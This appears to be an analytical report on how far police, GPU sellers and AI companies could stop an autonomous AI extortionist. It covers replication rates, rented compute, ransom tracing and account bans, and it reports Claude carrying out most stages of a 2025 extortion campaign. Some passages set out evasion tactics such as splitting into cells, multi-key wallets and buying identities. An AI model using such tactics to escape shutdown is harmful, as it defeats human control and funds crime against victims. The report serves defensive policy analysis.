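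The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) collects the objections. The simulated devices had an open port that required no login, and GLM-5.2 itself ran on a separate server because it was too big to run on them. Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, says the experiments showed neither hacking nor self-replication. The criticism is fair in that the experiments did not show a complete, independent replicator, but they do suggest that a shortage of GPU servers may not protect against small models for long.

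But cheap devices would be very slow. In another of these experiments, a 26-billion-parameter model split across 15 Android TV boxes produced 0.39 tokens, or pieces of words, per second, which is about 34,000 a day. If hacking one target took 200 queries of 500 tokens each, the cluster would need about three days. It would also be fragile, because each box holds part of the model. If each box had a 5% chance of going offline on a given day, all 15 would stay online only 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵).

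### When the number of copies grows

Suppose each copy makes *r* new working copies a day, and defenders remove copies at a rate *d*, so that a copy survives 1/*d* days on average. Starting from *N*₀ copies, the number after *t* days is

*N* = *N*₀ × exp((*r* − *d*) × *t*)

The number of copies grows only while *r* is greater than *d*, so each copy has to replace itself at least once before defenders find it.

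In a hypothetical case, each copy of the AI makes another every two days (*r* = 0.5) and survives for ten days (*d* = 0.1). Each copy therefore makes five more in its lifetime, and 100 copies become about 27,000 in two weeks. Ten days is plausible because Air and colleagues cite it as the median time organisations take to detect an intrusion.

In the other case, defenders remove copies no faster, but suitable machines are so hard to find that a copy needs 20 days to make another (*r* = 0.05). Each copy makes half a copy on average before defenders remove it, so the original 100 copies shrink to about 50 in two weeks and to 5 in two months. Making machines harder to hack can therefore defeat the AI even if nobody gets better at finding it.

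Palisade's results suggest how fast an AI could copy itself if targets were unlimited. A copy that made one attempt an hour and succeeded a third of the time would produce eight more a day. To stop the number of copies from growing, defenders would have to remove the average copy within three hours. On a real network, copying would soon slow because the copies would use up the easy targets. The Toronto worm added about three machines a day at first, rather than doubling at a steady pace, and then slowed as only the difficult ones remained.

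By the same formula, a single large takedown might achieve little. Suppose there are 10,000 copies under the conditions of the first case, and police delete 99% of them in one day. The remaining 100 would grow back to 10,000 in about 12 days if they could still find targets. Police would do better if they also patched the machines they cleaned, since the AI could otherwise return to them.

Police would also find it hard to tell how many copies were left. Conficker's bots could be counted when they contacted the sinkholes, but self-contained copies might never contact another machine. Defenders could estimate the number with a method biologists use to count wild animals. If one team found 200 copies and another team, working independently, found 150, and 30 were on both lists, there would be roughly 1,000 in total (200 × 150 ÷ 30). That assumes every copy is equally easy to find. If some were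 harder to find than others, both teams would tend to find the same easy ones, and the true number would be higher than the estimate.

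## How exposed would an AI's rented servers and compute payments be?

An AI extortionist running one of the best open-weight models would probably pay tens of thousands of dollars a month to rent hardware. Even if the AI made no mistakes, that would give defenders a seller to question, a payment to trace and a machine to switch off. But a weaker model can run on hardware that rents for a few hundred dollars a month, and extortion doesn't take much hardware. Defenders could probably stop an AI from renting on a large scale, but they would struggle to cut it off completely.

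### What the hardware would cost

A language model consists mostly of a long list of numbers called parameters. To run at a useful speed, it needs all of them in the memory of its GPUs. The memory it needs is

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

An extortionist could, for example, use Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anyone has been able to download and run it since early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each. Compressing them to 4 bits each cuts that to 1.4 terabytes, probably with some loss of quality. The GPUs also need memory for the text the model is processing, so about 1.9 terabytes in total would be comfortable.

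Kimi K3.1 Pro is strong enough to be worrying. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports that it also came first among open-weight models and 13th overall in Agent Arena, a ranking based on more than 17,500 sessions with real users.

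GPU rental prices vary a lot. In mid-October, renters paid $2.74 an hour for the H100, an older Nvidia GPU, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). The newer B300 cost an estimated $10.85 an hour in late November (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026). Some hardware is much cheaper on RunPod and Vast.ai, two marketplaces that overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices* tracks. The table uses these prices and a 730-hour month.

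| Hardware | Total memory | Price per GPU-hour | Monthly rent | Could run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 B300s | 2.3 terabytes | $10.85 | About $63,000 | Kimi K3.1 Pro at 4 bits |
| 24 H100s | 1.9 terabytes | $2.74 | About $48,000 | Kimi K3.1 Pro at 4 bits |
| 20 RTX PRO 6000s | 1.9 terabytes | $1.46 | About $21,000 | Kimi K3.1 Pro at 4 bits, slowly |
| 1 GB10 | 0.12 terabytes | $0.37 | About $270 | A 27-billion-parameter model |

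The third option may be hard to get because Vast.ai had only 15 offers for that version of the card when overfeed.news checked, and a model split between cards in different places would run slowly. An anonymous customer might also have to pay the advertised price for H100s, raising the bill for those to about $62,000.

A human gang needs no GPUs and might pay $2,000 a month for 20 ordinary servers at $100 each. An AI would also need such servers to publish stolen data and talk to victims. A successful extortionist could still afford the B300s, since one ransom of $254,000, the median of the payments Cable and colleagues traced, would cover four months' rent.

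The cheapest option, a single GB10, is less capable but still dangerous, because it could run Qwen3.6-27B, the model that copied itself from machine to machine in Palisade's test. An AI could avoid renting GPUs by running on hacked machines or by using a company's hosted model, although the company could close its account.

### What a rented machine gives away

An AI stops working when the GPUs it runs on are switched off, whereas a human gang keeps its skills when police close its hosting account. One set of GPUs can also run many tasks at once, so switching off a single server might interrupt dozens of attacks and negotiations.

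The seller would have a record of the customer's account, contact details, logins and payments. Investigators might be able to trace a payment to the AI's other purchases. The machine would also have a physical address, in a country whose courts could order somebody to unplug it.

Power use is a weaker lead. A server with eight B300s draws roughly 14 kilowatts, about as much as ten American homes. That would stand out in a flat, but not in a data centre that uses thousands of times as much.

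The hard part would be finding the GPUs that run the AI. A victim would see traffic from the ordinary servers the AI used for the attack, and the GPUs could be in another country. Investigators would have to trace the connection from those servers back to the GPUs, much as they look for the command server behind a botnet. They couldn't just search for customers running Kimi K3.1 Pro, because many businesses have legitimate reasons to run it.

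Providers have little technology to help them pick out an extortionist among their customers. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades how ready various methods are for use. It gives its lowest grade to software that monitors what a GPU is doing and to chips that report their own location. That grade means a method has no working prototype or that important details are still undefined. The highest grade goes to tracking chip shipments and inspecting data centres, which would show where the hardware is but not which customer is an extortionist.

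### From an abuse report to a seizure

A victim or security company would usually start by sending the hosting provider an abuse report, which says that one of the provider's machines is involved in an attack. The provider can then suspend the customer for breaking its terms of service, without waiting for a court or needing to know whether the customer is a person or an AI.

Hosting companies often forward a complaint to the customer and ask for an explanation. This is fair to a business whose server has been hacked, but it would also warn an AI that it might need to move. Sending a 1.4-terabyte model over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about three hours. An AI using a public model could download the model again elsewhere, so it would need to save only its notes, keys and instructions, which might take seconds.

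A provider could instead suspend the account without warning and keep a copy of the disks. Police would normally need a court order to search that copy or seize the machine. The disks might hold decryption keys, stolen data and the addresses of other servers, so wiping them to get rid of the AI would destroy some of the best evidence.

Police might also leave the machine running for a while to see which other machines it contacted, much as the FBI watched Hive from inside its network. Watching an AI would be riskier, since it might attack many companies a day and could move before police were ready.

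If the provider is in another country, police need help from that country's government or a treaty that lets them approach the company directly. Within the EU, the e-Evidence Regulation, which was due to apply from August 2026, lets investigators in one member state order a provider in another to hand over data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. An AI would need less than eight hours to move to other servers.

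Some hosting companies ignore complaints, as Virtualine apparently did before the FBI seized it. A GPU company that did this would risk more money, because a server with eight B300s costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Losing a few to a police seizure would hurt the business much more than losing the same number of ordinary servers. GPU companies are therefore probably more willing to cooperate, at least in countries where police can reach them.

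### Checking who rents GPUs

Identity checks would work earlier, by stopping an AI from opening an account. Barnett and colleagues suggest strong checks by cloud providers, online financial services and websites where people hire freelancers. The checks could establish who a customer is or only that the customer is human.

An identity check would not have to be perfect to be useful. An AI that needed a human name on its account would have to steal an identity or find somebody willing to lend one, and tactics that rely on human weaknesses would work on the person who lent it.

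In January 2021, an executive order directed the Commerce Department to require American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities, because foreign hackers were renting American servers. The department proposed a rule three years later but had not finalized it by the end of 2025. The EU's AI Act mainly regulates those who develop, sell or use AI systems, and it does not require companies that rent out GPUs to check their customers' identities.

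A rule aimed only at large customers would probably miss an extortionist. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. A threshold of 1,000 GPUs would catch somebody training a powerful new model, but an AI renting 24 H100s would be far below it. Lowering the threshold to 20 would catch that AI but still miss one renting a single GB10, and it would also cover many small companies and university laboratories.

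Small sellers make any such rule harder to enforce. The advertised H100 prices that EconoTimes cites come from 36 listings by 34 providers, which are only a sample of the market. If each of those 34 independently had a 95% chance of turning the AI away, the chance that at least one would accept it would be 1 − 0.95³⁴, or about 83%. If each had a 99% chance, that would fall to about 29%. Raising the worst sellers' standards would therefore matter more than making the best ones stricter.

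Marketplaces such as Vast.ai add another difficulty because their machines can belong to many owners. A rule would have to specify whether the marketplace or the owner must check the customer. The marketplace is the more practical choice, since it handles the payments and can block a customer from every machine at once.

Some GPU sellers take cryptocurrency, which avoids the identity check a bank makes before issuing a card, but the customer may still be traceable. If police know which wallet received a ransom, they may see a payment from it to a GPU seller and can ask that seller which machine the money paid for. Police could do better by freezing the money before the AI spends it.

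### The argument over paid compute

AI safety researchers disagree about how far such measures could go. They have argued about this since at least May 2024, when Segerie's *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* warned that the field was paying too little attention to AIs that could copy themselves and adapt outside anyone's control.

Some researchers think it would be hard to stop the AI's crimes but fairly easy to stop its payments for computing power. An AI outside human control would have to work on the margins of society while people kept trying to find it. The more copies it ran, the more traces they would leave. If it spent large sums, it would also have to fool the police and everyone it did business with.

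Others think that locking down small GPU servers would be very hard, because many GPUs are already scattered around the world in shops, offices and data centres, and some sellers ask few questions. One participant said they had just rented three servers, each with eight H100s, without any identity check. This is only one anecdote, but those servers could have run Kimi K3.1 Pro in compressed form.

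These researchers also expect a capable AI to split into dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own hardware and security habits. If there were 50 cells and police had a 95% chance of finding each, they would have about an 8% chance of finding all 50 (0.95⁵⁰). That assumes the cells don't make the same mistakes, which is doubtful for copies of one model.

Splitting up would also be expensive, because each cell would need its own copy of the model. Fifty cells running Kimi K3.1 Pro on H100s would cost about $2.4 million a month, or more than nine median ransoms, while 50 cells with one GB10 each would cost less than $14,000. An AI might therefore have to give up some capability to become harder to eliminate.

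Even the researchers who doubt that anyone could shut such an AI down completely accept that governments could limit its size. They don't expect it to reach 5% of the world's GPUs, and they think its position would worsen as governments and companies handled new chips more carefully. Many of the sceptics are considering whether an AI could grow powerful enough to rival the leading AI companies, which would take enormous computing power. An extortionist can do a lot of harm with one server, so for extortion the doubts about complete shutdown matter more than the agreement that the AI would stay small.

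Rohlf raised more basic doubts in 2024 about whether an AI could support itself. It would need computing power, storage, memory and a way to hold and spend money. A conventional bank account would probably require a stolen identity, though cryptocurrency might be enough. Rohlf also thought no model could yet find and exploit security flaws well enough to spread, and judged autonomous replication very unlikely in the short to medium term. Since the break-ins and copying tests of 2026, the doubt about hacking skill no longer holds, at least for poorly defended machines.

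The economic doubt has held up better, but Rohlf's own examples suggest that money would not be an obstacle for long. A single bug bounty, a reward that companies pay for reporting security flaws, might cover several months of computing. Ransoms might pay for training new models, which honest work probably would not. Unlike an extortionist, an AI doing honest work would have to compete with legitimate AI services, which would lower the prices it could charge.

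Police could try to make an AI that rents its hardware run out of money, even if the threat of arrest would not deter it, as Rohlf suspects. Rent is an exception to Rohlf's claim that "there is no cost you can extract from a large vector of numbers." With savings of $1 million and no income, an AI could run Kimi K3.1 Pro on H100s for about 21 months. On a single GB10, the same savings would last about 300 years. An AI short of money could also switch to a smaller or more compressed model, as Rohlf suggests, which would make its savings last longer but give worse results.

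### Data centres and private machines

An AI confined to data centres would be much easier to shut down than one that also ran on private machines. Barnett and colleagues call shutting down an AI in data centres relatively straightforward technically. Data centres have known owners with a business to protect, staff on site, and controls that can cut off a particular server without affecting the rest.

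Private machines give defenders none of these advantages. These machines include gaming computers, office workstations and servers in a company's back room, and their owners may not know that an AI is using them. Barnett and colleagues give monitoring or restricting consumer hardware their lowest readiness grade, and say that finding a widely spread AI could be "effectively impossible".

A model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro needs far more memory than a single consumer machine has, so for now the strongest models would mostly run on professional hardware. According to Barnett, most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. But the number of AI chips elsewhere is growing, and smuggled chips may leave no records that governments can follow. Barnett proposes limiting direct sales to small buyers and having them rent from large data centres instead. That would keep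 more GPUs where somebody could switch them off, but an AI could also rent them unless the data centres checked their customers.

Barnett's wider plan would do little against an extortionist. It would ban training AI models above a certain size and bring large groups of chips into monitored data centres, but people could keep running existing models, which Barnett does not consider catastrophically dangerous. An extortionist could use one of those. Extending the controls to every small group of GPUs would be much more intrusive, and Barnett thinks it might be too difficult even for far more dangerous models.

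If ordinary measures failed, governments could consider emergency ones. Barnett and colleagues suggest first finding the AI's hardware, for example through its internet addresses, and stopping its spread by fixing security flaws and asking people not to cooperate with it. If the AI were on many private machines, they suggest research into last resorts, namely shutting down parts of the electricity grid, disabling electronics over a wide area with an electromagnetic pulse, and using cyber weapons that reach very large numbers of computers. They are unsure whether any of this would work.

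Barnett cites a 2025 RAND report that explores similar measures, including high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and an attempt to shut down the global internet. Even these might fail, partly because some data centres are shielded against the pulses.

No government is likely to do anything like this to stop an extortionist. If shutting down the internet cut the world's economic output by just 1%, it would cost about $3 billion a day, nearly three times Chainalysis's estimate of the ransoms victims paid in all of 2023. Blackouts would also hit the hospitals that counter-ransomware work is meant to protect. These options make sense only against an AI that threatens something far worse than extortion.

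Switching off machines also does not delete what is stored on them. A compressed copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro fits on an ordinary hard drive, and a person or a program could restart it when the power came back. Barnett says nobody has yet solved the problem of proving that every copy of a model is gone. Trying to do so for a public model would achieve little, because anyone can download it again. Police would do better to look for the AI's instructions, notes, keys and money, which a fresh copy of the model would not have.

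## How exposed would its ransom money be?

An AI's ransom money would be about as easy to trace as a gang's, but harder to freeze. Police usually freeze cryptocurrency when it reaches an exchange, and criminals use exchanges mainly to get ordinary money for things like houses and cars. An AI could buy much of what it needs with cryptocurrency. But its software would need access to the keys that control the money, so police who found the right machine might find the keys too.

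### How police follow a ransom

Bitcoin's public ledger shows the addresses, amount and time of every payment. An address is like an account number with no name attached, and whoever has its private key, a long secret number, can spend the coins there. Anyone can follow coins from one address to the next, but a name usually appears only when the coins reach a company that checks its customers' identities, such as an exchange.

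Tracing often starts with the victim's payment, which the extortionist can't hide. Cable and colleagues studied negotiators, who have less reason than criminals to hide their payments. Starting from one group of addresses that probably belonged to a single negotiator, they identified 465 further addresses that had probably received ransoms, worth $401 million in total. Even an AI that made no mistakes would receive money from negotiators like this one.

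The trail becomes harder to follow as the money moves. Europol warns that criminals now move money across several blockchains within minutes (republished in FDIC OIG's *Ransomware gangs cut off from EUR 336 million ‘AudiA6’ crypto laundering pipeline*). Tracers also infer some of the links between addresses. In the Bitcoin Fog case, a tracing company argued that blockchain analysis was more an art than a science, according to Thomson Reuters, but the court accepted the analysis as evidence.

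An AI could demand Monero, a cryptocurrency designed to hide who paid whom. Few extortionists seem to demand it now. In US Treasury data cited by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, bitcoin made up 97% of reported ransomware transactions, and only 2% of reports mentioned Monero. Bitcoin is probably easier for a victim to buy in a hurry.

### The key to Colonial Pipeline's ransom

Police can take bitcoin without anyone's cooperation if they have the private key. In May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, paid the DarkSide group about 75 bitcoins. The company quickly told the FBI, which traced 63.7 of the coins through several transfers to an address whose key it had, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Seizes $2.3 Million in Cryptocurrency*.

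The FBI recovered 85% of the bitcoin that Colonial Pipeline had paid DarkSide, but bitcoin's price had fallen since the payment. Gizmodo's *DOJ Seizes $2.3 Million in Cryptocurrency From Hackers After Colonial Pipeline Cyberattack* puts the original ransom at $4.4 million, so the $2.3 million recovered was just over half of what Colonial had paid. DarkSide's leak site had gone offline before the seizure, so the seizure did not cause the group to close.

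The Department of Justice did not say how the FBI got the key. If it came from a server, the same method could work on an AI. If a gang member handed it over, police could repeat that with an AI only if they found a person with access to its money.

### The frozen wallet from Maastricht

An exchange or broker that holds a customer's coins can freeze them without the customer's private key. Cl0p attacked Maastricht University in December 2019, and the university paid almost €200,000, according to Observant's *Maastricht University gets ransom back (with profit)* (2022). Dutch investigators froze a wallet containing part of the ransom in February 2020. They also asked a broker about a wallet that had received 4.5 bitcoins and used the answer to identify its Ukrainian owner, BNN Bloomberg reports.

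The frozen money was worth €40,000 at first and about €500,000 by 2022, according to Maastricht University. Bitcoin's price rose much less than that, so the wallet may also have held other cryptocurrencies. The university eventually got back more than it had paid.

The freeze was a much smaller loss for Cl0p, which kept attacking, as Meurs and colleagues note. The group had reportedly extorted more than half a billion dollars by June 2021 (Krebs on Security, 2021).

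Nobody can freeze bitcoin that its owner keeps in a private wallet, because no company controls the currency. But issuers can freeze stablecoins, which are tokens designed to keep a steady value, usually against the dollar. *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report*, by Chainalysis, notes that issuers such as Tether often do this when they learn that criminals are using the tokens. Stablecoins account for 84% of illicit cryptocurrency transactions by value, according to Fortune (2026), but ransomware groups still mostly use bitcoin.

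### AudiA6

Police can also close the services that launder ransoms, as they did with AudiA6, which was popular with ransomware gangs. Customers sent it stolen cryptocurrency and got "cleaned" cryptocurrency back within about an hour, minus a commission of 3% to 10%. Eurojust's *Cryptocurrency money laundering site shut down thanks to coordinated investigation* (2026) says the service is suspected of laundering more than €336 million between 2022 and 2025. It relied on thousands of exchange accounts opened with stolen or purchased identities.

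On 10 June 2026 police arrested two alleged administrators in the country of Georgia and seized more than 30 servers. They froze €692,000 in cryptocurrency and seized another €86,000, together about 0.2% of the suspected total of €336 million. They also took more than 80 vehicles and several properties. A commission of 3% to 10% on the suspected total would have earned the operators €10 million to €34 million, some of which they had apparently spent on cars.

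The suspected total is less certain than the amount seized. The IRS's *Two charged in connection with cryptocurrency money laundering service* (2026) reports that AudiA6 received about 10,333 bitcoins from 2021 onwards, worth about $390 million at the time. Only 393 came directly from known criminal sources. Investigators say other criminal money arrived indirectly, but they don't say how much.

The closure of AudiA6 probably did more damage by removing the service than by taking money. Investigators also found more than 6,000 identity records linked to its accounts, and published the email domains it had used so that exchanges could block other accounts. But criminals have many other ways to launder money. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) cites an estimate that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. All the money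 AudiA6 received over its lifetime would be less than 0.5% of that.

### How much police get back

Chainalysis had traced about $820 million in ransom payments for 2025 by the time of its annual estimate, and expected the total to reach about $900 million as it identified more, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. Payments probably changed very little from 2024, for which the early count was $813 million. The 8% fall reported in *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop* (Trent, 2026) comes from comparing the early count for 2025 with a later, fuller count of $892 million for 2024.

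There seems to be no published figure for the share of ransom money that police recover. They seized just over $1 million from BlackSuit, which, with its predecessor Royal, had extorted more than $370 million (Flores Bustamante, 2025, *Law Enforcement Strikes BlackSuit (Royal) Ransomware, Seizing Funds and Infrastructure*). That is about 0.3%. To recover 10% of the $820 million, police would need to make about 36 seizures the size of Colonial's in a year.

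Police can sometimes tie up much larger sums, such as the €41 million in the StealC action, though it is unclear how much of that was ransom money. Each recovery makes it harder in principle for criminals to reinvest, as Flores Bustamante argues, but a group that loses 0.3% of its income can still buy almost everything it could before.

### Houses, cars and computing power

A criminal who wants a house usually has to turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money and put a name on a contract. When Ukrainian police searched homes and other places linked to Cl0p in June 2021, they seized a Tesla and other expensive cars. A criminal can have someone else buy the car or open the bank account, but that person becomes a possible witness.

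An AI would mainly want computing power, servers and access to victims' networks, and it could buy some of these with cryptocurrency. Access brokers already accept it, and The Record reports that they received about $14 million in traceable payments in 2025. It also reports that the average price of access fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026. Chainalysis put the median ransom for 2025 at $59,565, enough to buy access to about 135 networks at the 2026 price, though many would probably be of little use.

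An AI could also leave most of its money untouched for years, spending only what it needed for hardware. A person who never spent the money would gain little from the crime.

Waiting to move the ransom may not protect it, though, because the ledger is permanent and the Bitfinex case shows that investigators may still be watching when stolen coins move years later. A new AI extortionist with no savings also couldn't wait long, because it would have to pay its first month's server rent almost immediately.

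The ransom money may reach an exchange even if the AI never uses one. A company that rents out GPUs has to pay for staff and electricity, so it will probably sell some of the cryptocurrency it receives. If the exchange recognises the coins as ransom money, it might freeze the company's account. The AI would already have used the computing power, but the company would have a strong reason to check its next customer more carefully.

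Some sellers may want to be paid in stablecoins because bitcoin's price changes so much. An AI that kept its savings in stablecoins could lose them all if the issuer froze its addresses. It could keep bitcoin instead and swap only enough to pay each bill, which would leave the issuer little to freeze.

An AI would usually need a helper or a false identity to open an exchange account, and AudiA6 shows that criminals can get such identities in large numbers. An AI could have used the service as easily as a gang, because customers arranged everything through private messages and got cryptocurrency back. An AI might therefore get around identity checks by paying a commission of a few percent, at least until police closed the service.

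### Where an AI would keep its keys

There is no real case to study, so what follows is reasoning about how an AI extortionist might store its keys.

A person can write a private key on paper and hide it. An AI that pays its own bills needs a way to use its keys without human help. It could store them encrypted on disk, but it would have to decrypt a key to make a payment, which would put the decrypted key in the machine's memory. Police who copied the memory before switching the machine off might get the key, but if they switched it off first, they might find only an encrypted file. Some newer processors encrypt their memory, which would make copying it less useful.

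Police could get the key and still lose the money. If another copy of the AI had the same key, it could move the coins as soon as it noticed the seizure, just as ALPHV used its copy of a key to take back its leak-site address. Police would have to transfer the coins to their own address immediately. They would usually have more time after arresting a criminal who has no partners.

An AI could make a single seizure less damaging by using a wallet that needs several keys. Suppose the AI runs on five machines, and police have an independent 20% chance of seizing each one in a given year. If every machine holds the same full key, police have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting it that year. If each machine holds a different key and a payment needs any three of the five, police must seize at least three machines, and their chance falls to about 6%.

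Under this arrangement, the AI could never spend the money if it lost three of the five keys through crashes or unpaid rent. JadePuffer's agent failed to save even one encryption key in June 2026, so an AI like that might lose its money even if police did nothing. A more careful AI could keep backups, but each backup would give police another place to look for keys.

### Which methods would still work

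| Method | Does it rely on the owner wanting to spend? | How an AI might avoid it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taking the private key | No | Spread several keys across machines |
| Freezing by a stablecoin issuer | No | Keep savings in bitcoin |
| Freezing by an exchange | Mostly | Pay sellers directly in cryptocurrency |
| Closing a laundering service | Partly | Use another service, or spend traceable coins |

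Anyone who has the private key can move the money, whether it belongs to a person or an AI. A stablecoin issuer can also freeze coins without knowing who owns them. Freezing an exchange account depends much more on human spending, because it works only if the money passes through the exchange. It would also reveal less about an AI. In the Maastricht case, the broker's records led to a suspect, but an AI's account might lead only to someone whose identity it had bought.

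Closing a laundering service is harder to classify. Criminals launder money partly to enjoy it safely and partly to stop police from tracing it to their servers and partners. Only the second reason would apply to an AI, but police could still trace the money to the AI's hardware.

An AI might also put up with larger losses than a person would. Suppose it collects four ransoms of $59,565 a month and its only cost is the $63,000 rent for eight B300 GPUs. It could keep paying the rent until police took about 74% of its income. A gang with the same income and costs might give up well before that, because its members would have to live on whatever was left.

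## Can AI companies stop an extortionist by banning its accounts?

A ban can stop an extortionist that depends on one company's model, but often only until the extortionist finds another way to get access. A ban doesn't affect an extortionist that runs an open-weight model on its own machines. By late 2026, the best open-weight models were only months behind the best models that companies host.

### How companies find abuse

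A hosted model runs on a company's computers, and customers send it text over the internet, so the company can check their requests. It uses classifiers, programs that score requests for signs of abuse, and looks for links between new accounts and known criminals, such as a shared internet address. Investigators also search for suspicious activity and follow up on outside tips.

These methods can work quickly. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a North Korean group that opened four accounts in October 2024, using internet addresses and domains that security researchers had already linked to it. Automated checks banned two of the accounts before the group had typed anything, and it abandoned the other two. But the same report describes a Chinese group that used Claude, Anthropic's model, in a nine-month campaign against Vietnamese targets. Investigators found that group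 through a one-off search.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Most users wanted help with preparation, such as writing malware. Only 54 used the model to move between machines inside a victim's network, and these tended to be the most dangerous. The share of users the researchers rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the rise. The study covers only users Anthropic caught, so it can't show how many went undetected.

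Attackers are rare among a company's customers, which makes automatic bans risky. Suppose 1,000 of 10 million customers are attackers, and a classifier flags 90% of the attackers and 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 900 attackers and about 10,000 innocent customers, so only about 8% of the flagged accounts would belong to attackers. Many of the innocent customers might be security testers, who do much the same work with permission. A person therefore has to check many of the flagged accounts, and an attack may continue in the meantime.

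A ban closes the account, but the attacker keeps any stolen data, passwords and tools. The company also can no longer see what the attacker does next.

### The August 2025 extortion campaign

In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used Claude Code, its tool for writing and running programs with Claude, to steal data and extort the owners. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the stolen data rather than encrypting the victims' files.

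The criminal gave Claude a file of standing instructions, which falsely described the work as authorised security testing and set out preferred methods. Claude then helped at every stage:

- **Finding targets:** Claude scanned thousands of the gateways that staff use to log in remotely, looking for weak ones.
- **Breaking in:** It identified important servers, extracted passwords and advised on gaining wider access while the intrusion was under way.
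- **Avoiding detection:** It disguised a hacking tool so that Windows' built-in security software would not recognise it. When the first attempts failed, it suggested other methods.
- **Stealing data:** It extracted and sorted bank details, patient records, social security numbers and export-controlled defence documents.
- **Extortion:** It used victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes that appeared when their machines started up.

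The notes usually demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in bitcoin within 48 to 72 hours. Claude also wrote "profit plans" that weighed blackmailing the organisation against selling its data or extorting the people named in that data.

OODA Loop quotes Jacob Klein, head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, saying that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". That slightly overstates Claude's role, because a person had set the goals and methods. Anthropic also describes Claude preparing demands and negotiating advice, but does not describe it bargaining with victims.

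Anthropic banned the accounts, began building a classifier for this kind of activity, added another detection method and shared technical details with partners. Its investigators had found this campaign, too, through a one-off search, so its routine checks had apparently not been enough.

The ban came too late for the 17 organisations. Anthropic gives no figure for ransoms paid, but if every organisation received a demand in the usual range, the demands totalled between $1.3 million and $8.5 million. At 17 victims a month, banning the criminal a week earlier would have spared about four organisations. After the ban, the criminal could still have threatened existing victims by email without AI.

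According to The Japan Times (2025), Anthropic called the campaign "unprecedented". A year later it had several comparable cases to report.

### Attacks on somebody else's account

Some attackers described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) used stolen API keys, so they did not need accounts of their own. An API key is a secret code that lets a program use a company's service at the key owner's expense.

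Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it, took more than a terabyte of data from one technology company. In another intrusion, they reached the data of about 200 customers of a software company. They also stole AI keys from several victims and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

A Russian-speaking extortionist stole about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it. The extortionist then tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into revealing its keys, and automatically switched to those keys for further attacks. A follow-on campaign targeted about thirty AI companies in four days.

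In a third case, a French-speaking political activist used only stolen keys for a month and broke into at least 14 organisations. The activist's software rotated between the keys so the attacks would blend in with the owners' ordinary requests.

A stolen key therefore gives an attacker free use of a model and hides who is using it. Using someone else's access to a language model in this way is called "LLMjacking". The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) describes fraudulent charges of up to $1 million at some organisations. JadePuffer's agent also searched for AI keys, so an AI could in principle steal access to a model for itself.

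AI agents now also seek other kinds of access. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reports that Perplexity, an AI search company, blocked an agent looking for passwords to its Amazon cloud services, and that related attacks obtained cloud passwords at two other companies. With such passwords, an AI could use servers, and sometimes hosted models, at the victim's expense.

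A provider that notices the abuse can cancel the stolen key, but the owner's products may then stop working until the owner installs a new key. A spending limit would stop a thief even if nobody recognised the attack.

Blocking individual requests has a different advantage, since it applies no matter whose key the attacker uses. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic's most capable models now automatically block requests for activities such as ransomware development and mass data theft. In the period its 2026 report covers, Anthropic found no malicious cyber operations on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and attackers used its weaker models instead.

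### Microsoft's case against a ring of key thieves

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using customers' keys to make illicit content with its Azure OpenAI service, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. The thieves had collected the keys from public websites. Microsoft cancelled access and also sued that December, about five months after the discovery.

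Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) names four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It alleges that members of their ring ran "reverse proxies", servers that used stolen keys to relay users' requests to Microsoft's AI service. Some of these proxies also worked with other companies' models. Hackread's *Microsoft Disrupts Storm-2139 for LLMjacking and Azure AI Exploitation* adds that the ring resold this access.

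Users of the service made sexual images of celebrities, and Microsoft does not accuse them of extortion. But an extortionist could buy access from a similar ring without stealing any keys. TechRadar's *Microsoft names cybercriminals who created explicit deepfakes* reports that Microsoft got the ring's code taken offline and that a court let it seize a domain. Those measures would also hinder an AI that relied on the service, while naming the defendants puts pressure only on people.

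### How often do banned users come back?

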